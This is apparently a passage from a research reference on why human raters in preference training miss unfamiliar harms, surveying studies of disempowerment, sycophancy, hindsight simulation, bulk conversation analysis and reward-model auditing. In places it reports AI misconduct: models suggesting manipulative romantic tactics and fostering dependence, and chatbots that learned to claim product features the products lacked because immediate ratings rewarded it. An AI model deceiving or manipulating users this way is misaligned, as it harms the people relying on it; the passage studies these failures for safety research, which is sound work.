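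In one of the published examples, a user with a report due at 5pm has not eaten, cannot concentrate, and asks the model to "just decide for me". Both answers tell the user to eat something and then go back to work. The first phrases this as commands, while the second adds that the user knows the situation better and asks which option sounds more doable. Claude Opus 4.5 classed only the first as disempowering, and the preference model gave it a much higher score (0.838, against −0.139 for the second). But telling a hungry person to eat lunch seems harmless. Many raters would prefer the first answer for good reasons, and a developer who trained against every answer like it would make the model less useful.

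The preference model was less favourable to disempowering answers than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest. Something else in its training may have counteracted users' preference for such answers, much as OpenAI's main reward signal had limited sycophancy until the company added thumbs data.

### Whether users want to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not treat deference as a harm in itself. Children defer to their parents, and people who use GPS lose the ability to navigate by the stars without losing anything that matters to them. If the ratings do reflect a desire to defer, users understand that they are letting the model decide and are happy to do so.

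Anthropic emphasises that users were not passively manipulated. They asked questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answers. Actual harm was much rarer than potential harm. In the December sample, about 10% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. About 2% of those with similar potential for action distortion showed signs that the user had acted against their own values.

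These proportions are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if it showed in the same conversation. Someone who loses a friend over a message that Claude wrote has no reason to tell Claude about it. But even if the true figure for action distortion were ten times higher, most of these conversations would not have led people to act against their values.

A thumbs-up is also poor evidence that users prefer disempowering answers to the alternatives. Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings apply to whole conversations, and that nobody knows how users would have rated different replies. In one conversation about a custody case, a woman might have forty useful exchanges and one in which the model calls her former husband a narcissist, then give a thumbs-up because of the forty. The experiments on quarrels avoid this problem because they assigned people to an AI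 at random, though they compared two extremes that few people would meet.

Some users probably do want to defer, so developers should not assume that everyone who defers is making a mistake. The presumption in favour of raters who could themselves be harmed often applies here, but only to those who know the likely consequences. The user who asked what to do about lunch knew them well enough. The man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him does not know them, but he would give the same rating.

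## Helping raters notice and report unfamiliar harms

Since some users cannot tell that a model has misled them, it matters who else rates its responses, what those raters know beforehand, and whether they can report a reaction they cannot explain. Developers can change all three while still relying on human judgment. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on a small scale and have seldom checked whether a model trained on the new ratings does less harm.

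### Recruiting people an answer could hurt

A developer can recruit people who already recognise a harm that the current raters miss. Early rater pools had plenty of room to expand. Mockaitytė (2025), in *Unheard and Misunderstood*, notes that InstructGPT's ratings came from 40 contractors, and those for Anthropic's early models from about 20 workers, all based in the United States. People in 193 countries can now rate ChatGPT's answers, but usually with a thumbs-up or a simple choice instead of InstructGPT's seven-point scale.

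For the birthday text, the obvious raters to recruit are people who have regretted sending a message that a model wrote, and people who have received one. About 19% of raters had to recognise the harm before the learned reward turned negative, so three recruits in every twelve raters would be enough if all three recognised it, but not if only half of the recruits did.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how well a reward model predicts the choices of a group of raters when another group outnumbers it. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences and trained a single reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. *Procedural Fairness Failures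 in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes poor results for minorities to averaging, and recommends keeping different preferences separate when fitting the reward model.

### Choosing a jury

One way to keep them apart is to decide explicitly whose judgment counts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method for this. They used it to detect toxic comments, but it could also score a model's answers. It has four steps:

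1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, using her past scores and the groups she belongs to.
2. Fill the seats of an imaginary jury by description, for example by giving four of twelve seats to Black women.
3. Draw 100 juries from the raters who fit, predict every juror's score, and average the scores within each jury.
4. Take the middle one of the 100 averages as the verdict.

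The seats can depend on the comment, so that more women judge comments about women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people had scored comments from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 for Black raters. Giving the model each rater's group memberships reduced the average error to 0.81. Adding what the model had learned about the individual reduced it to 0.61, and to 0.65 for Black raters. Group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement, which is another reason to recruit people for their knowledge as well as their group membership.

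Online moderators then designed their own juries. These contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data, and on average they changed 13.6% of the verdicts. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the new verdicts were better, because there is no independent standard of toxicity to check them against.

The method needs enough raters of each kind and personal information about every rater, such as race or sexual orientation, which could leak. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fill a jury with racists, and they want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries. The method also predicts jurors' votes from comments people have already scored, so if nobody has rated anything like a new harm, the jury's verdict on it is mostly a guess.

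### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method that does not require anyone to state a group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Training aims for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

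Here $u$ is a group, $r_u$ is its reward model, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over messages and answers, and KL measures drift from the reference model. Training repeatedly finds the group that the current policy serves worst and improves the policy for that group.

The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each range covers three pairs of groups.

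| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first group ten times larger | 54–56% | 45–46% |
| Ordinary, equal groups | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| MaxMin | 55–58% | 56–60% |

The MaxMin models apparently learned from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where the gain is modest. With only 50 test questions, chance could explain a difference of a few points. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair when the worst-served group is also rare in the data, the case that matters most for unrecognised harms.

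In principle, the method could remove the 19% threshold. Suppose the harmless birthday reply is worth zero to everyone, and the harmful reply is worth 0.4 to raters who don't recognise the harm and −2.6 to those who do. The harmful reply always leaves the second group worse off, so training makes it very rare whether that group is 10% of raters or 1%.

But this depends on where each group's scale starts, and comparisons show only the gaps between scores within a group. If we subtract 5 from every score the majority gives, the majority's choices stay the same, but it becomes the worst-served group and training favours the harmful reply. Someone therefore has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

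The method could also group raters by a disagreement unrelated to the harm, such as whether they like long answers, because people who recognise one rare harm may agree with everyone else about nearly everything else. Those people could then be scattered across both groups. A group with a false concept of harm would also have as much influence as a group with a good one.

### Teaching a concept before rating

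A developer can explain a concept to the existing raters instead of finding people who already have it. Sap's dialect experiment suggests that even a sentence can change ratings.

In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop that taught 16 queer people with AI backgrounds a framework for looking for four kinds of harm: in a system's content, in the conduct it enables, in the contact it creates or cuts off, and in the contract that users accept. Each group of four then spent half an hour applying the framework to one type of system.

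A form about the text of an answer would cover only the first kind. The group that examined an advertising-funded chatbot noticed that it could use someone's account of coming out to sell her things. The group that examined a therapy chatbot worried that constant validation would keep young people from seeking professional help. They also recognised that the chatbot might do more good than harm for someone who could not safely see a therapist, so the lesson had not taught them only to criticise chatbots.

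Pranav and colleagues had no comparison group, so these participants might have raised the same concerns without the lesson. The worksheets may also have led the four groups towards similar findings.

Raters who have just learned a concept may see it everywhere, so a good lesson would include near misses. For example, it could pair an answer that decides whether a user should leave her husband with one that tells a hungry person to eat lunch. To test the lesson, the developer could give taught and untaught raters a mixture of real cases and near misses. If taught raters mark down more of both than untaught raters do, they have become stricter without becoming more perceptive. People who have suffered the harm should help choose the real cases, since a developer who is new to the concept may choose badly.

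### Comparing notes before rating

Developers cannot teach raters a concept that nobody has yet. They could give raters a chance to form one by talking, as the women in Ithaca did, if they invited people who share an experience to discuss some answers before scoring them.

*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) shows what such conversations can add. The researchers used comics to draw out the views of people who use mental health services and of peer specialists, who support others with problems like those they have had themselves. Participants saw some promise in language models, but feared that they would displace the authority peer specialists have from their own experience. A rater scoring one answer would be unlikely to think of this. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) consulted civil society organisations about healthcare chatbots.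 The researchers had planned highly structured interviews to collect questions and ideal answers, but soon switched to free discussion.

Neither project tested whether discussion improves ratings. Discussion can make ratings worse if raters start repeating what others have said, as Garven's interviewers got children to do.

Raters could reduce this problem by writing down their reactions before the discussion and scoring the answers alone afterwards. The developer would keep both records. If the group arrives at a new concept, the developer would then show the same answers to similar people who were not in the room, without mentioning the concept. If these people object to the same answers, the group has probably found a real harm.

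### Saying where a judgment comes from

When two ratings conflict, a developer usually cannot tell whether either rater has first-hand experience of the matter. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked raters to supply this information. Thirty crowd workers named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and explained how their background had affected their judgement. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five of the workers later gave hour-long interviews.

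Some workers drew on their own experience, while others imagined themselves in someone else's position. The part of their background they drew on also depended on the text. One Black woman wrote about gender when judging the job advertisement and about skin colour when judging the beauty product, so a fixed demographic label would not have captured all of her reasoning. Some workers volunteered limits of their judgment, such as a tendency to overlook the needs of disabled people. A developer could use such remarks to decide which answers to send to someone else.

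A beauty advertisement promised "flawless fairness". One woman liked this because she was unhappy with her skin, and another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Averaging their scores would hide that the phrase appealed to one woman's insecurity and insulted the other.

One worker called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed while explaining her judgment that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. She already knew what discrimination was but had missed this harm, and being asked to explain was apparently enough to make her notice it.

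The study does not show how often this happens. Every participant got the same prompts, so there was no comparison group, and Arzberger and colleagues had deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. The explanations also need careful reading, because one worker wrote mainly about people on low incomes but labelled her comment "gender", and Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed how easily people justify choices they never made.

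### Reports that need no category

Raters who feel uneasy without knowing why need a way to report it. A form could let them highlight a passage and mark it as wrong without choosing a category. Mockaitytė points out that a forced choice does not let raters reject both answers, so the form could also add that option.

*Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice* (Turgut, 2025) tested a more elaborate form with eight people who have ADHD. Users compare a passage with their own experience and can select from a list of categories. They can then rewrite the passage or suggest a better source. Developers can use the original and rewritten answers as a preference pair in training.

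Participants also tried a form modelled on those in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All eight found Turgut's form easier for reporting inaccurate terms, and seven found it easier for reporting stereotypes. They often supplied corrections on Turgut's form, whereas they tended only to indicate that something was wrong on the other form.

But the new form expected a correction, and some participants weren't sure what the right answer was. Some also thought the subtler of the two flawed answers they saw was not worth reporting. Both problems would probably be worse for a harm that nobody has described. Turgut argues that a flag alone is not enough because developers who lack the concept won't know how to fix the answer, which is a good reason to invite a correction but not to require one.

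Open reports will also bring many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 answers include 1,000 drafts of messages to relatives, and 100 of those drafts contain an unrecognised harm. Raters report 60% of the harmful drafts and, for unrelated reasons, 2% of everything else. The developer receives 2,058 reports, and 97% of them are false alarms. But raters reported 7.8% of the drafts to relatives and only 2% of other answers, so the drafts stand out once the developer groups the reports by topic.

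These numbers are invented, and real groups would be less tidy. People might report the drafts because the writing is bad or because someone has organised a campaign. An unusual number of reports is therefore a reason to investigate an answer rather than penalise it. Investigators can interview the people who reported it, look for consequences, and show similar answers to new raters. Grouping also fails if the harm is spread thinly across every topic, or if too few people react to it.

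### How to read an unclear report

Fricker's advice to listeners gives a developer with 2,058 reports a reason not to discard the incoherent ones. Beverley describes Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice as a set of conversational skills for understanding marginalised speakers charitably. Listeners should allow that someone who gives a halting account may lack the words for her experience, instead of assuming she is confused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, people trying to explain a poorly understood experience tend to seem less credible, and a prejudiced listener may trust them even less.

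This suggests that developers should choose which reports to follow up by the number of similar reports and the possible consequences, rather than by how clearly the rater writes. Whoever follows up should ask the rater what happened, what it felt like and what it resembled. Asking "did the model manipulate you?" would supply the answer, as the McMartin interviewers' questions did.

An unclear report may have other causes too. One of Arzberger's workers wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which leaves open whether she approved. Another said in her interview that she had left out her approval of a passage because it seemed obvious. A third wrote just "Women", which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision not to put in more effort. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, argues that we need to look at how people are communicating to understand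 their silences. Crowd work rewards speed, so a comment may be short more because of the job than because of the worker.

A listener can follow Fricker's advice without accepting every report. They can take seriously the possibility that someone lacks the words to explain a concern and still find, after asking, that the answer did no harm.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI received a report of this kind from testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but it launched the update anyway. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

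OpenAI has carried out some of its plans. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes results from a sycophancy test, and its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds new tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

But these tests cover known problems. For unfamiliar harms, the relevant promise is to act on testers' impressions, and neither document describes a launch that OpenAI stopped or delayed because of them. This doesn't show that the company broke its promise, since it may have had no occasion to act on it or may have done so privately. If OpenAI published its testers' objections to each model and what it did about them, outsiders could check.

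### Harms whose victims are unknown

A developer cannot recruit the victims of a harm without knowing who they are. In January 2020, for example, nobody could have listed Long Covid patients to consult. Any plan that depends entirely on choosing the right groups in advance therefore fails.

It does less damage if developers use the reports to guide recruitment. Turgut's form includes a question about whether an answer wrongs a particular group, and Turgut suggests using the replies to decide whom to recruit as raters. A developer could also invite people who make similar vague reports to talk to each other, even if they have no obvious characteristic in common. Long Covid patients became a group in much this way. A varied pool of raters makes the first reports more likely, particularly if people who have experienced one harm are more alert to others, as the image-safety ratings suggested.

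None of this works if nobody reacts at all.

### The burden on the people harmed

The people best placed to recognise a harm may find it distressing or risky to help. One of the men Arzberger interviewed found it emotional to recall his childhood, and a woman hesitated to share personal details until she received assurances about her data. Participants in Pranav's workshop pointed out that queer workers who label hateful content have to read hatred of people like themselves all day.

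For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), researchers surveyed survivors using wording meant not to distress them, and checked every LLM answer by hand before showing it to them. This seems right, but survivors cannot explain what is wrong with an answer they never see. The check also cannot protect them from harms that the researchers don't recognise.

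*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* found almost no correlation between people's judgments of helpfulness and those of some language models, so a model may not be a reliable substitute for the people affected. The five organisations it consulted were willing to help but had time for only a few hour-long sessions, not for writing sample answers or applying detailed scoring guides.

It therefore makes sense for the people who supplied the concept to spend their time on what only they can do. They could describe the harm and choose examples, and other raters could learn from these and do most of the rating. The people who supplied the concept would then check a sample of the results, and the developer should pay them as experts for their work.

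## Finding harms without relying on raters

Sometimes no reader reacts to the harm in an answer, so a better rating form or a more varied group of raters will not reveal it. Developers then need evidence that does not depend on readers' reactions. They can measure what happens to people afterwards, search conversations in bulk, describe in words what their preference data rewards, or replace raters with written principles and a model that applies them. Each method still needs human judgment somewhere, so it can miss a harm that people have no concept for.

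### Measuring what happens afterwards

A developer could randomly assign users to one of two versions of a model, then compare the two groups months later. Companies already assign versions at random. OpenAI did so in a test before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the test measured whether people liked the model and didn't track effects on their lives, such as whether they were still speaking to their families.

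Suppose 10% of people fall out with a relative in a given year, and a model that writes cutting messages raises this to 11%. A trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a billion users could run a trial that large, but few universities could.

The developer still has to choose what to measure, but can track broad outcomes such as illness, debt and lost friendships without having a concept of the particular harm. Carmita Wood's employer could have recorded her pain and her resignation without knowing the cause of either. Measuring many outcomes also produces false alarms. If a trial compares two equally harmless versions on 40 unrelated outcomes, there is an 87% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The developer would have to check any surprising result on new users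 before acting on it.

A trial like this takes months, and running it is hard to justify if the developer already suspects that one version is harmful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation, which in simplified notation are:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

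Here $s$ is the user's actual situation, and $U(s)$ is how well she can expect to do in it. The average on the left uses $b$, her beliefs after talking to the model, and the average on the right uses $w$, the beliefs of a separate world model that was not given the conversation.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely tells her that it does, which leaves her 90% sure. The foresight value, which is what she expects the television to be worth, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while a world model that knows the specifications gives a hindsight value of −1. Training on immediate ratings can reward the chatbot for misleading her, because her false belief raises the foresight value, but training on hindsight offers no such reward. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot cause them.

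Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model played the customer and decided whether to buy. The simulation then showed it whether the product met the customer's needs, and it judged which of two conversations had been better. Chatbots trained on judgments made without this outcome information learned to claim features that the products lacked. During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their outcomes got worse.

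Then 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. The outcome score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
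|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Their second ratings differ clearly, which is good evidence for asking people again once they know how things turned out.

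But these shoppers had the concept of a television without an 8K screen and were missing a fact, which the experiment supplied. For the birthday text, a simulation might show that the sister stopped speaking to the user for three months. A rater could object to that without any concept of disempowerment, so the method can help raters who lack a concept if the harm leads to something they already dislike. It won't help if the simulating model fails to predict the quarrel or leaves it out of its report. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, such as the slow loss of the ability to write to one's family.

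Delayed ratings from real users avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they still reflect the user's own. The man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him will probably still be grateful for the response a month later.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots only on shopping, but the hindsight version also did better on a general test of hallucination, scoring 0.50 against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. If honesty learned in one setting carries over to others, hindsight training might reduce some harms that work by deceiving people, even ones nobody has named. However, the hindsight version barely improved on the same benchmark's measure of sycophancy.

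### Searching conversations in bulk

Unlike simulations, records of real conversations show what users and models actually did. Clio, an analysis tool from Anthropic, lets researchers study these records without reading people's messages. A model describes each conversation, the tool groups similar descriptions, and the researchers read a summary of each group.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study disempowerment. One summary describes users who asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The model supplied the exact wording and emojis, told them to "wait 3-4 hours" before replying, estimated their chances and suggested manipulative tactics. Another describes users who called the model "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A rater shown only one romantic message would not have noticed these patterns.

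Examining more conversations also helps reveal rare patterns. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 6,000 would appear about 250 times in 1.5 million, but a rater who judges 50 answers would probably never see it.

However, Sharma and colleagues chose three kinds of distortion in advance, along with conditions that might make them worse, such as users' vulnerability, and rated conversations for these before grouping them. They found details that nobody had specified, such as the advice on timing, but within the categories they had already chosen.

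A more open search would group all conversations and look for whatever had become more common since the last version of the model. This requires no theory of harm, and it can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any single answer, as OpenAI's count of goblins showed. But an increase often has an innocent explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in users' feedback data, particularly after May 2025, but could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started sending feedback.

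The descriptions can also hide a harm. A model that fails to detect the harm in the birthday text might label it "helps users write personal messages", and a researcher reading that label would not look further. It seems safer to have the model record what each side said and did, and leave the evaluation for later. Rosenberg's notes on the orphanage infants remained useful for the same reason.

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to examining one conversation at a time. Dependence that builds up over fifty separate conversations would therefore look like fifty ordinary requests. Linking a user's conversations would reveal it, but would also reduce the user's privacy somewhat.

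### Describing what a dataset rewards

A developer can also check the ratings for problems before training a model on them. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the developer can summarize them in a page of plain statements about which answers raters tend to prefer, and ask people to object to any preference that seems wrong. This would suit people who have suffered a harm and have only an hour to spare.

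Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, produce such a page in five steps:

1. Show a language model each pair of answers with the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have a model apply each principle to the pairs, and count how often it gives the rater's choice.
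5. Discard principles that predict badly or rarely apply, and list the best of the rest.

In one of three datasets examined for bias, raters preferred the answer with a numbered list in 73% of the pairs where this principle applied. In another, raters chose the answer that was "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" 57% of the time.

The fifth step can remove principles that would reveal unrecognised harms. By default, it drops any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, because such principles may not generalise. If messages to relatives make up 1% of a dataset, it would drop a principle about them however well that principle predicted raters' choices. A developer looking for harms should lower this threshold and accept a longer list of principles.

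In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to express these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then names each feature from five examples, and the researchers check the name against other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

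On LMArena, a public website where people compare models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs where refusal was most pronounced and found that people had preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals of toxic requests. They reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer.

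The people who made those choices had presumably noticed that the answers were obscene or dangerous and wanted them anyway. A harm that raters don't notice could be harder to find this way. For the birthday text, the autoencoder might well find a feature that separates answers like A from answers like B, but a language model might name it "warm and supportive". Readers would then see that raters prefer warm and supportive answers, which sounds ideal. So readers need to see the feature's strongest examples as well as its name. Movva and colleagues recommend looking at examples for similar reasons.

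The descriptions can also mislead in the other direction. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the users' questions. The finding still matters, even though it does not show what the raters valued, because a reward model might learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere.

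Perhaps the most useful part of this method needs no ratings. Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. The prompt writers for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, had the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. A developer who finds that no feature corresponds to passing judgment on absent people knows that raters will have little chance to object to it, and can add suitable answers before paying for any ratings.

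### Written principles and model judges

Constitutional methods, such as the one Anthropic uses for Claude, replace raters' choices with a model's choices based on written principles. This is very useful when few people recognise a harm, because one person who understands it can write the principle. In the birthday example, a principle such as "do not pass judgment on people who are not present" could turn the reward negative even if no rater recognised the harm.

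Applied too literally, the sentence would stop a model from telling a woman whose husband hits her that he is abusing her. The judge has to work out which cases the author meant, using whatever concepts it already has.

An experiment by Findeis and colleagues shows roughly how far principles can move a judge. They reversed every human choice in a dataset and extracted principles from the result. Without these principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time. With them, it agreed 66% of the time on pairs it had not seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A capable judge can therefore follow principles that go against its training, but in this test it departed from them in about a third of cases. Newer models probably do better, and a principle against an unfamiliar harm would seldom contradict a judge's training so completely.

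Somebody must also think of the harm before writing a principle against it. A developer could try to avoid this with a very general principle, such as "choose the answer that is better for people", but then the result depends on what the judge counts as better.

### Whether models lack the same concepts

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, by Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed, uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model erases or misrepresents human experiences because it lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand them. The example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. Kay and her co-authors argue that such misunderstandings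 are common to a whole culture, so neither developers' safety mechanisms nor raters detect them.

This is a philosophical argument with examples, not an experiment. The smiles do not prove that a concept is missing, because a model may contain information that it does not use. A language model asked whether a nineteenth-century sitter would have grinned for a photograph could probably explain why not.

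The scores of the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested depended little on whether an answer was disempowering, while Claude Opus 4.5 could usually identify disempowerment when asked about it specifically. A developer could check for this kind of gap by asking a model judge which answer is better, what could go wrong with each, and, given a definition of the harm, which answer contains it. A judge that fails only the first question can detect the harm but gives it too little weight, so a written principle should help. If it also fails the third, a principle probably won't help.

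Developers may also be removing text that would have taught models such concepts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tools on sentences from the web that mention people's gender or origin. Four were filters that developers use to clean training text, and three were guardrails, which are models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers.

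Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. One guardrail flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. The sexual word list and all three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Two annotators who judged 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

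These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two annotators, both linguistics students, would have removed 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their audit does not show that filtering left any model without a concept. A model can still learn a concept after many documents are removed if others explain it. The danger is greatest for a harm that only its victims have described. A word list can remove innocent mentions of body parts, and Carmita Wood's story is partly about a man brushing against her breasts. If the women in Ithaca had spoken out online, such a filter might have removed their testimony before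 any model could learn from it.

Model judges probably miss some, but not all, of the harms that raters miss. A model is trained on far more text than any rater has read, including accounts by people whom developers would never think to recruit, so it may detect harms that only a small group understands. It is much less likely to detect a harm that nobody has written about.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* also raises the more hopeful possibility that models, because they differ so much from people, may be less bound by existing concepts and could help people articulate experiences they struggle to describe. A model could propose a hundred new kinds of harm in a minute, but people would still have to find out which were real, like Long Covid, and which were spurious, like drapetomania, a mental illness once attributed to enslaved people who fled.

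### Nine centuries of text

If people's moral concepts have changed before, perhaps a model could learn from the past how they will change next. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for studying this. It divides 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 by century and uses the text from each of the nine centuries to further train a small and a large version of Llama 3. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of their time.

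A model's answers to thousands of questions, grouped into 19 dimensions such as loyalty, fairness and willingness to deceive, represent its values. A method for aligning AI faces three tasks. In the first, it receives preferences from each century in turn and has to keep up with them. In the second, it has to approximate the values of later centuries it has not yet seen. In the third, the AI also influences the simulated people, and the method scores well if their values still develop roughly as they did in history. This last task reflects the worry that an AI trained on today's values might keep people's values from changing.

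Qiu and colleagues compared methods that follow current preferences with methods that continue past trends. On the prediction task, where a perfect score is 45, the best result for following was 31.7 and the best for continuing a trend was 31.3. On the third task, following scored 38.6 and continuing a trend scored 39.0. They call these results exploratory, and the differences are too small to show that forecasting moral change helps.

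Unrecognised harms pose a more basic difficulty, because a trend can show that people care more about fairness than their grandparents did, but it cannot produce a concept that none of the earlier texts contain. The researchers also ruled out such concepts in advance by removing questions that depended on relatively new terms, so that every century's model could answer the rest. They call the emergence of new concepts a "foundational challenge" and note that such concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress.

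The historical models also show modern influence. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on any from the thirteenth century. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the King was that "in many monarchies" people consider the King to be appointed by God, which reads more like a modern encyclopaedia than a medieval subject. The collection is almost entirely in English, and a modern model cleaned it and translated older passages into modern English. Qiu and colleagues report that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

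ProgressGym is therefore best suited to testing whether a training method adapts when people give more or less weight to values they already have. It provides little evidence about which harms people in 2126 will recognise.

### A proposed experiment

None of the studies above started with raters who lacked a concept and tested which remedy compensated for that gap. The following design is this reference's own proposal.

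The experiment needs a harm that specialists understand well and many other people don't. One candidate is reassuring people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who ask again and again, for example, whether they locked the door or hit someone while driving. Reassurance calms them for a while, but therapists think it helps keep the disorder going. To most readers it simply looks kind, so they like it. People also liked the verdict on the sister, which is why it was so hard to correct.

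Therapists and people with the disorder would write 1,000 messages from users caught in this cycle, and 1,000 from users with ordinary worries for whom reassurance is fine. Each message would have two equally warm answers, one with the reassurance and one without. The researchers would screen raters by asking what might go wrong in several short conversations, only one involving this harm. They would keep the raters who did not notice the harm and assign them at random to five groups.

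| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Control | Raters take a lesson on an unrelated subject, then compare answers as usual |
| Teaching | Raters take a lesson of the same length on reassurance and obsessive doubt |
| Hindsight | Each answer comes with a simulated account of the user's next month |
| Description | Raters compare answers as usual, then read what their choices reward, with examples, and may ask for pairs to be relabelled |
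| Principles | Raters write general principles for good answers, and a model applies them |

A separate team would run the last three groups without knowing which harm the experiment was about. If they knew, they could hardly avoid simulating the right consequences or asking leading questions.

The researchers would train a reward model on each group's data, starting from the same language model. They would then use new messages to measure the gap $g$, which is the average score of the answers without reassurance minus the average score of the answers with it. For the obsessive messages, $g$ should be positive. The share of the penalty that a remedy restores is

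$$R = \frac{g_{\text{remedy}} - g_{\text{control}}}{g_{\text{teaching}} - g_{\text{control}}}$$

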